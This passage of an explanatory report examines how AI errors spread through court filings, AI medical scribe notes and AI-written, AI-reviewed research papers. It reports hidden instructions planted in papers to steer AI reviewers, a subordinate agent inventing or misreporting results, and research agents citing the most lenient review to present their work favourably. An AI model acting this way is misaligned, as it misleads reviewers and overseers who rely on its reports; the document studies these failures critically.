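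Some courts also require parties to disclose when they have used AI to prepare a filing (Ehrlich, 2025). Judges can learn from the disclosure how the filing was prepared, but not whether its claims are supported. If Noland's brief had carried a note that ChatGPT had edited it, someone might have searched for the quotations earlier, but a lawyer who had checked every case would have had to attach the same note.

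Judges have also changed their procedures. Wingate now requires a second independent review of every draft, with printed copies of all the cited cases attached, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The printing rule is a simple check that the cases exist, because nobody can print one that doesn't. It also lets the reviewer look for each quotation and read the passage around it.

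In August 2025 the US federal judiciary's rules committee published a draft of Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for public comment until 16 February 2026. The rule would apply when one side offers machine-generated evidence, such as a program's reconstruction of a car crash, without an expert witness. The judge could admit the evidence only if it met the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods that fit the facts of the case. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. At the comment stage, the draft still needed approval from the judiciary's governing body and the Supreme Court, and Congress could then have blocked it.

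Rule 707 would not have changed the outcome in Noland or Shahid, because a citation in a brief is legal argument, not evidence. It could matter when one program's output feeds into another and the final result goes to a jury. The side offering the result would have to show that the method was reliable, even with no witness to question about it.

### Stopping the copies

Eldar Haber, in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, argues that the law should do more to stop errors from spreading, and not only try to prevent each one. An invented citation, on his account, can pass from a brief into a law firm's store of old briefs and into court opinions, and it looks more legitimate with each use. He proposes action at five stages:

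1. **Prevention** reduces the number of flawed outputs.
2. **Containment** intercepts them before anyone adopts them.
3. **Control** governs how professionals use AI output in their work.
4. **Mitigation** corrects decisions that rested on false information.
5. **Resilience** prepares institutions for later risks.

Shahid supports his emphasis on copying. Fining the lawyer for the first filing would have punished the error, but only a check before the judge signed the order could have kept the two cases out of it. The appeal court mitigated the harm by vacating the order, but only after the wife had paid for an appeal.

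Software can also spread an invented case, as happened after *Mata v. Avianca*. The judge attached a copy of one of ChatGPT's inventions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to a UNC Law Library author, Westlaw and Lexis both imported the full text of the fake case and added links to the citations in it, some of which led to other fake cases. The databases had automatically processed the text as case law despite the watermark.

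Within days, both companies had replaced the text with an image that nobody could search or link to. They now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented citations and leave the citations in the text without links. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count. Only one court had cited *Varghese*, as an example of a fake case when it disciplined a lawyer.

This is the kind of containment Haber wants, and the companies achieved it without a new law. But *Varghese* was the easiest kind of fake to flag, because the judge had already identified it. The warnings depend on a court noticing the invention first. If the wife's side in *Shahid* had not looked up the two cases, no database company would have had a reason to flag them.

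Stopping a faulty order from spreading can also conflict with keeping a record of it. Withdrawing the order makes people less likely to copy from it, but Senator Charles Grassley asked Wingate and Neals to put their original orders back on the public record, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The databases serve both purposes by keeping the text and disabling the links.

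Two of Haber's other claims are weaker. He writes that professional liability rules presume intentional misconduct, but the California court fined Mostafavi while accepting that his conduct was unintentional. Haber also says that hallucinations increase as models improve, citing press reports from May 2025. If Charlotin is right about the cause of the 2026 decline, better models now invent fewer cases. Haber's claim that the remaining errors are harder to see is better supported. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

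None of these cases shows a later court relying on an invented decision because an earlier court had cited it, which is the kind of spread that worries Haber most. Either it is rare or nobody has noticed it. Researchers could find out by running every citation in recent published opinions through a lookup tool and checking by hand any that the tool can't find.

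## Clinical notes written and read by software

A doctor's note is often the only record of a medical consultation, so later readers may have nothing to check it against. Many doctors now use an AI scribe, a program that records the conversation and drafts the note. Other software later processes the signed note, so a false sentence that remains from the draft can affect a decision by a clinician who wasn't at the consultation.

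### From the consulting room to the next clinician

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged consultation about chest pain. The doctor asks about allergies, but the patient's answer is inaudible on the recording. The scribe's note nevertheless lists an allergy to aspirin, a drug that doctors normally give early when they suspect a heart attack.

The test ended with the note. In a working clinic, the false allergy could go further:

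1. A speech recognition program turns the recording into a transcript.
2. A language model drafts the note from the transcript.
3. The doctor reviews and signs the draft, which becomes part of the patient's record.
4. Other software reads the record to summarise it, assign billing codes or suggest a diagnosis.
5. Another clinician reads the summary and withholds aspirin.

The note stopped being reliable when the scribe filled the gap, in step 1 or step 2. The doctor who signs the note can still correct it because she heard the patient's answer. Any person or program that uses it after her has only the note, unless somebody asks the patient again.

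### Errors in the transcript

Speech recognition programs have always misheard words, but newer ones can also write sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, on more than 13,000 clips from a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. That would be about 50 clips with harmful inventions.

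Whisper invented more text for speakers who paused longer. It tends to produce text even when there is nothing to transcribe. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Barański and colleagues (2025) gave a later version recordings without speech, and it produced text for 40.3% of them. Much of this was filler, such as repeated acknowledgements or phrases from subtitles. Consultations also contain silences while the doctor examines the patient or types.

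These rates don't apply directly to AI scribes, because scribes may use other speech models and the model that drafts the note may leave out a sentence that doesn't fit. But developers have trained other speech models, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, and those models may have learned to make the same errors. A clinic that used one of them to check Whisper would risk missing errors that both models make.

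### Errors in the draft

Fox and colleagues ran 142 staged consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. A language model searched the notes for possible errors. That model and one from another company then tried to refute each possible error, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes.

The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. One scribe halved a dose of paracetamol. Another replaced ibuprofen in a medication list with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one of those calls, the doctor said that an examination was impossible, but the note still described the patient's rash as an examination finding.

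The scribes also invented names, sexes and dates. In a real clinic, the patient's record would often supply these, but the scribes in the test had no record. Not counting these errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

The share also depends on how strict the reviewer is. One of the models upheld 9.3% of the candidate errors in a sample when told to refute an error whenever that was defensible, and 79.0% when given a lenient instruction. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. A physician co-author confirmed 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician confirmed 12 of 12. But they also accepted all 13 rejected candidates in their samples, so they may have tended to agree with anything that looked like a finding.

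Some published rates are much lower because they are per sentence rather than per note. Asgari and colleagues (2025), whom Fox and colleagues cite, found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in notes written by a language model. If a note has 25 sentences and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9853^25, or 31%. Both rates could therefore describe the same scribe, although the two studies counted slightly different errors.

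*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who assessed 356 AI drafts of their own notes from real visits in the summer of 2024. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information in the wrong place or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. One draft falsely stated that a patient had diabetes. In 5.3% of the drafts, the physician saw a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected the error. The physicians were volunteers working from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they may have missed some errors.

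Notes written by people also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison (Palm and colleagues, 2025) in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' own notes on the same visits. If that is right, the fair measure of an AI scribe's risk is how many more errors its notes contain than physicians' notes do.

A scribe can also pass on an error from earlier in the conversation. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues staged five consultations between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician, with an interpreter who made 20 scripted errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and another carried 12. The recording also contained the original words, so the scribes could have avoided all of these errors.

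The scribes did much worse with what patients said than with what clinicians said. Together they passed on 18 of 20 errors in the interpreter's English translations of patients' words, but only 5 of 20 in the Spanish translations of clinicians' words. In one scene, the patient said he didn't hear well and had a ringing in his ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and one scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems". The patient had made no such denial, and another doctor could take it as a reason not to ask about his hearing.

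### Review before signing

The scribe's vendor measured how much the Davis physicians changed in 960 of their notes. They changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and 14.9% of the notes went into the record unedited. These figures don't show how many errors remained, because the physicians may have left a draft unedited when it was correct, or missed a wrong dose in one they edited heavily.

Some errors are easy to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg", which means plant care. Replacing ibuprofen with nifedipine is more dangerous because the result looks like an ordinary medication list. Omissions may be even harder to spot because, as Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety*, the note does not show them.

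A doctor checking a sentence she dictated knows what it should be, but she has to check an AI scribe's wording against her memory of a conversation. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that notes had the highest approval rates when clinicians wrote them together with AI, though an approved note may still be inaccurate.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) covers 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, of which clinicians used 132 and discarded the rest. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft among those they used and 0.69 among those they discarded, so their judgement did filter out errors. But a few subtle errors were slightly more common in the drafts they used. One of these, failing to direct the patient to more urgent care, was more common by 1.1 percentage points, which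 is only one or two of the 132 drafts.

Editing a draft doesn't necessarily improve it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians supervised g-AMIE, a program that interviewed simulated patients and drafted notes. The physicians thought 40% of the sections they reviewed needed an edit for a clinically significant reason. Independent evaluators who compared edited and unedited notes found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care.

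Doctors therefore probably correct some of a scribe's errors before signing, but none of these studies shows what share. A signature also makes any remaining error more credible, because later readers will assume the doctor confirmed everything in the note.

### Software that reads the signed note

Programs that read notes can introduce errors. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) tested language models, some very small, on assigning codes from ICD-10, the international catalogue of diagnoses. Some invented codes and diagnoses, even when the system retrieved reference material for them. Some also shortened or changed the doctor's note when instructed to copy it word for word.

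In *Large Language Models Demonstrate Widespread Hallucinations for Clinical Decision Support*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted false details in simulated patient cases and counted how often language models repeated or elaborated on them. The highest rate without safeguards was 83%, according to Medical Economics (2025). A warning in the prompt lowered the rate, but not to zero. Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, adds in *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that a single misleading phrase can lead to a confident wrong answer.

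The same group later took real hospital discharge summaries and added one false recommendation to each. In an example from HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the altered summary for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus advised him to "drink cold milk". Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted errors in discharge notes more often than errors in social media conversations. The University of Nebraska Medical Center says the test covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions nine models and more than a million prompts.

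A model with enough medical knowledge could reject the advice about cold milk, but it would have no medical reason to doubt the false statement that this patient is allergic to aspirin, because many people are. Neither a better model nor a warning to watch for medical errors would reveal that mistake, since detecting it requires evidence from outside the note.

### How one wrong entry becomes several

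Sorin and Klang point out that a signed note may, for example, be copied into a later note, summarised in a referral, or relied on for orders, billing codes and disease registries. Much of this copying began before AI scribes. Clinicians routinely copy text from old notes into new ones, and *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* lists errors spread this way among the known risks of existing records.

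Suppose the doctor signs the note that lists the aspirin allergy. She refers the patient to a cardiologist, and the referral letter repeats the allergy. The cardiologist's note repeats it from the letter, and a hospital admission note repeats it from the cardiologist's note. The record now contains four documents from three clinicians, each with a different date. A program that summarises the record finds four mentions of the allergy and nothing that contradicts it.

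This is circular reporting, since all four entries depend on a single inaudible answer. The usual signs of a source's reliability mislead readers here, because the copy in the hospital's note looks more recent and more authoritative than the original. Even the patient may become a source if a nurse asks him to confirm that he is allergic to aspirin and he agrees, assuming that an earlier doctor found this out.

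Correcting the first note doesn't correct the copies, just as a correction to the original skill file for react-codeshift didn't reach its forks. A reader can look for details that only an original observation would supply, such as what the reaction was and when it happened. Four entries containing only "aspirin allergy" are a reason to ask the patient an open question. How often clinicians copy scribes' errors seems to be unknown.

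### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Experimenters have tested the last link by giving physicians advice that contained deliberate errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the normal recommendations, and the other half received versions with errors in three cases.

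About 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with normal advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with normal advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

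These averages include the three cases without errors. If the flawed advice did no harm in those, the gap in the other three was about 28 points. But the comparison group had good advice, and no group worked without advice. Part of the gap may therefore come from the good advice helping, so the trial doesn't show how much worse physicians did with flawed advice than they would have done alone.

Radiologists seem to follow wrong advice even more readily, and experience protects them only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the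 suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Both experiments ended at a diagnosis, but a study of an older technology, cited in *Black Box Warning*, also covered treatment. Clinicians accepted a false automated reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

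### Why the rates don't multiply into a rate of harm

No published study appears to have followed one error from a recording to a treatment decision. Rabotin and colleagues covered the links from interpreter to scribe to note. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) comes closest to covering the later links. It examines how padding and unwarranted diagnoses that one language model adds to notes affect other models that read them, but not what clinicians then do. Sorin and Klang have called for studies that follow errors from the visit through the signed note to later notes, orders and AI summaries.

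Without such a study, it is tempting to combine the separate results:

| Link | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation to draft | Notes with at least one confirmed error | 31.3% |
| Draft to signed note | Drafts that doctors left unedited | 14.9% |
| Signed note to other software | Highest rate at which models repeated or elaborated on a false detail | 83% |
| Software to physician | Loss in diagnostic score | 14.0 points |

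Multiplying these figures gives 0.5%, but this is not the share of consultations that end in harm, partly because the rows measure different things. The first counts notes with any error, the third counts planted details, and the last is a difference between average scores, not a probability.

Even rates from the same clinic can't be multiplied to find the share of signed notes that contain a hallucination from the draft. At Davis, 11.5% of the rated drafts contained a hallucination and 14.9% of drafts went unedited. The product is 1.7%, but the true share could be close to zero if doctors left only the correct drafts unedited and fixed the rest, or close to 11.5% if they changed the style and missed the hallucinations. Calculating it requires the share of hallucinations that remain after review.

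Doctors presumably remove the most obvious errors from a draft, so those that reach other software are harder to detect than the average error in a draft. In the trial, by contrast, physicians faced errors that the experimenters had chosen and put into half of the cases. Errors are rarer in practice, which may make physicians less watchful.

A false entry may also never matter. The false aspirin allergy is harmless until the patient needs aspirin, but it does great harm if he has a heart attack. A researcher could measure more of these effects by planting errors in staged consultations, as Singh and Pawar did in their financial reports, then having one group of doctors sign the notes and another treat the patients from AI summaries.

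### Time saved

The benefit of scribes is easier to observe than the harm. In its first evaluation, the cardiology clinic in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* spent about 30% less time on documentation per outpatient visit, and its doctors made more eye contact with patients. The article also cites an American evaluation at several centres, where doctors reported significantly less burnout within 30 days. These results are encouraging, but the 30% figure comes from one clinic's own evaluation.

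The saving also depends on what the AI scribe replaces, and a clinic without human scribes has more to gain. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study by Morey and colleagues that compared an AI scribe with human scribes in 710 emergency visits. Physicians using the AI scribe wrote more of the note themselves and spent more time on it.

Ideally, the same study would measure both the time scribes save and the errors they make. Fox and colleagues mention a randomised trial of two scribes by Lukac and colleagues (2025), with more than 48,000 visits in the scribe groups. The trial surveyed physicians about errors but did not check the notes. Any measured time saving also accounts only for the review that doctors actually did, so stricter review would reduce it.

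### Proposed checks

A scribe could link each sentence of the note to the part of the recording that supports it. A doctor who followed the link for the aspirin allergy would find that the answer was inaudible. But she might not follow it, as readers of AI search answers seldom open the links. A stronger version would leave out any sentence that had no supporting passage until the doctor confirmed it. Links can't reveal omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. Links can also mislead. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint. A link to the first remark would have seemed to confirm the error. Later readers could use the links only if the clinic kept the recording.

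A label such as "drafted by AI" shows how a note was written but not which statements lack support. The disclosures that some courts require have the same weakness. Once nearly every note in a clinic carries the label, clinicians will have little reason to look at it. A label on a single statement, such as "answer inaudible", would be much more useful, as long as it stayed with the statement when somebody copied it.

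There is some evidence that specific warnings help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice contained errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group saw both, the trial can't show whether the traffic light or the accuracy figure helped. The trial also tested diagnostic advice, and other models can assess the reasoning in such advice but could not have determined whether a patient had said he was allergic to aspirin.

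That requires comparing the note with other data about the patient, such as the allergy list, the pharmacy's records or the appointment system. If the pharmacy had been dispensing aspirin to him for years, software could flag the new allergy before the doctor signed. Such checkers can be fairly accurate. In a benchmark by Chung and colleagues (2026), cited by Fox and colleagues, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays.

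However, once the false allergy is on the allergy list, every later note that repeats it will match the record and pass the check, so the check has to take place before the first note enters the record. A mismatch doesn't always mean an error, because patients develop new allergies and stop taking drugs. The doctor would still have to decide, but only about a few flagged statements instead of a whole page.

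Some comparisons need neither a language model nor medical judgement. If the appointment system lists a telephone call, the note should not contain findings from a physical examination. A simple rule could hold back a note with such findings until the doctor removed them.

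## Research papers written and reviewed by AI systems

A research paper reports events that its readers did not witness. Journals and conferences therefore use peer review, in which other researchers judge whether each submission is sound and new. When one language model writes a paper and another reviews it, the reviewing model works from the paper's claims, and readers may take an acceptance to mean that somebody has tested those claims.

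### A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

In October 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference where every paper had to have an AI system as its main author, with people allowed as co-authors. Most conferences forbid AI authors and reviewers, so researchers often hide how they use AI. The organisers wanted to study this use in the open. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened.

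The organisers of Agents4Science received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the other 253 from 1 to 6, using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers. They held a single round of review to keep the process simple, so authors could not reply.

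The AI reviewers decided the outcome of 174 papers on their own. No human expert scored those papers, so the results can't show how many good ones the models rejected.

| AI reviewer | Average score given | Average distance from the human score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The models agreed moderately about which papers were better, with an average correlation of 0.48 between their scores, but they used the scale very differently. If Gemini scored every one of these 79 papers higher than the expert did, the experts' average was at most 3.27, well below the 4.0 each paper needed to be sent to the experts.

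The organisers had adjusted the reviewers' instructions until their scores tracked human scores on papers from ICLR, another machine learning conference. People presumably wrote most of those papers, so the adjustment may not work as well for AI-written ones.

A separate program searched the web for every reference. It found no problem in 111 papers (44%) and flagged at least one reference in the other 142. A flag meant only that the search had found no match, so some flagged references may be real but obscure or mistyped. Another program looked for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers and found them in two papers, neither of which the organisers accepted.

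### What the text of a paper can show

The AI reviewers did find errors. One noticed that a paper gave a statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. All three noticed that another paper's abstract named a different gene from the rest of the paper as the best predictor of patients' outcomes.

A reviewer who has only the text can find such contradictions, check whether the paper has the required parts, and compare its claims with established facts. These checks don't show whether anyone ran the experiment or whether the data exist. Because the paper gives two values for the statistic, at least one must be wrong. If it had given 0.0148 in both places, a reviewer would have had no reason to ask whether anyone had calculated it. The bixonimania preprints, by contrast, stated that they were made up.

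*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that was designed to study bias but also shows how far an AI-written paper can get. A research agent wrote papers using the keywords of 100 human-written ICLR submissions. The agent predicted its results and wrote them up, because running real experiments would have been too slow. An AI review system then scored both sets of papers from 1 to 10, with 6 as the pass mark.

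The system accepted 78% of the papers with predicted results and 49% of the human-written ones. When it compared a machine-written paper with a human-written one on the same keywords, it scored the machine-written paper higher in 66% of cases and lower in 26%. The research agent revised its rejected papers in line with the reviews, and the system had accepted all of them after two rounds.

DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed the papers, but the pattern persisted when Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 as reviewers. Human judges then compared the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, and preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written one in 33.3%. People can also be fooled by a paper whose results nobody measured, but these judges were less inclined to prefer it.

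### Whether AI reviewers favour AI-written text

Part of the machine-written papers' advantage may come from their style. Li and colleagues had a model rephrase 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the content, and the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. *Style over Substance?* (2026) also found that wording can change the outcome of an AI review even when the research stays the same.

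In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored human papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The larger increase for AI-assisted papers may not be favouritism, because those papers were weaker on average and AI-assisted reviewers were lenient towards weak papers whoever wrote them. When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, the extra increase shrank to about 0.1 points, which could be due to chance.

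Those reviewers were people who used a model to some degree. When GPT-4o reviewed papers alone, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, whatever their quality. This leniency makes bad papers look almost as good as good ones, but it would not by itself put the bad ones ahead. A preference for the style therefore better explains the results of the simulation, whose rephrasing test kept the content fixed. It is less certain how often this preference reverses the order of two papers, because Li and colleagues gave the human judges the 15 pairs with the widest score gaps, where the AI reviewer was most likely to be wrong.

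### Models that make the same mistakes

Agents4Science used AI reviewers from three developers, which helps only to the extent that the reviewers miss different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

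Some wrong options tempt both people and models more than others, so models' errors should overlap somewhat more than random choice would predict. But Kim and colleagues also found that errors overlapped more between accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model grades another, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would give the same answer, and marks a correct answer as wrong if its own answer is wrong. In their tests, graders overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

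Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues convert the average correlation between errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

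n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, this gives 1.4. The number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how accurate the majority will be.

Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce the correlation between them, which averaged 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies still did better on their own, with 93.3%. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the mixed group did best.

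*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also reports that an auditor from Google's Gemma family and a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The experimenters had expected models from different families to make different errors. Pairing a model that seldom gave a definite verdict with one that usually did worked better. The second stage added 10 percentage points where the errors overlapped least and 3 where they overlapped most, though the comparison covered only six set-ups.

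Taking a majority vote among models can discard correct answers. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

All these tests used labelled answers, but a new research paper has no answer key. The 0.48 correlation between the Agents4Science reviewers' scores doesn't measure shared errors, because competent reviewers should agree about good papers.

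### Two papers graded by the original researchers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model normally receives. One or two researchers from each original team, who knew far more about the question than an ordinary reviewer would, then graded the agent's paper.

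The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Viet Nguyen, who graded the data paper, objected that the agent had tested a few signals inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that none existed. David Africa called the other paper's experimental choices "bizarre" and thought its results came from choices made after the fact.

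The agents' own automated reviewers raised most of these faults. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, wrote that the personality traits were "hand-picked" and that six failed statistics did not prove the general claim. It did not recommend acceptance in any round.

The human graders saw how serious the faults were, but the AI reviews listed the fatal ones among many minor ones and mostly gave a "Weak Reject", one or two grades too high. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to run a different experiment. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside review tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that verdict in their final reports, so anyone who read only the report would have got too favourable an impression.

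Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and the graders had already chosen their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that because both papers were bad, the results don't show whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would reject any paper. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

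### AI-written reviews at other conferences

Reviewers at ordinary conferences also use AI, often against the rules. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. The figure comes from Pangram Labs, which makes and sells the detector.

Pangram tested for false alarms on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT came into wide use. It reports that the detector labelled none of them fully AI-generated and about 1 in 1,000 lightly edited by AI. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) says the test covered over 10,000 reviews. If none of 10,000 were wrongly labelled fully AI-generated, the true rate of that error is probably below 0.03%, or about 23 of the reviews at ICLR 2026. False alarms therefore can't explain the 21%, unless human reviewers have since started to write like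 models. The test doesn't measure how many AI-written reviews the detector missed.

A flag also applies only to the wording of a review, not the judgement behind it. Some reviewers may have read the paper, formed an opinion and had a model write it up. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

Sharma and colleagues, who don't sell an AI-text detector, estimated that models had written more than 15% of the text in 26.65% of reviews at the latest ICLR conference they studied, almost twice the previous year's share. They estimated the same for up to 49% of metareviews, in which a senior researcher summarises the reviews and recommends a decision. A model may therefore be summarising reviews that other models wrote.

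In 2026, another conference, ICML, assigned reviewers to one of two policies, a ban on AI or permission for limited help. Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the policy had almost no effect on which papers were accepted. But the experiment compared rules, which many reviewers broke, so it doesn't show that AI use is harmless. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model.

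The organisers also hid instructions in the papers for any model that read them to include certain phrases in its review. This caught about 2% of authors, who had to review papers in order to submit their own, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. The blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* adds that the organisers checked some 800 flagged reviews by hand and rejected about 500 papers by the reviewers responsible. Differences between the groups explain part of the gap between 2% and 22.5%, but the method could also catch only reviewers who gave the model the file and left the phrases in.

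### Where AI review helps

Human reviewers set a modest standard for AI reviewers because their decisions are inconsistent. NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

People also overlook errors that a program can find easily. GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, examined 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them, or about 1%, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Each paper had passed at least three reviewers, and one citation named "John Doe and Jane Smith" as authors. Looking up each citation's title, authors and links could have exposed the inventions.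 A search for the title alone might have missed some, because some citations combined details of real publications with invented authors or links.

The evidence for AI reviews themselves is weaker. The Agents4Science reviewers found real contradictions, but the organisers don't say how many of these the human experts had missed. *Prestige over merit* (2025) mentions a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which 27% of reviewers revised their reviews after receiving AI feedback. This shows that they found the feedback useful, but not that it was correct. Li and colleagues had people check 174 problems that AI reviews had raised and that a rewrite could address. The revised papers improved on 81.

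AI reviewers seem to do best with narrow questions that have a definite answer. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), smaller models came close to the leading ones at judging proofs when each prompt covered one specific kind of check. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that GPT's reviews referred to particular tables, figures and equations more often than human reviews did. Such comments, unlike an overall score, point an author or editor to something in the paper they can quickly check.

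Access to the evidence matters too. Five times in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result. The agent in charge caught all five errors before they reached the final paper. It had been told to double-check the others' work, and it could presumably open the files behind their claims, unlike a reviewer who receives only the finished paper.

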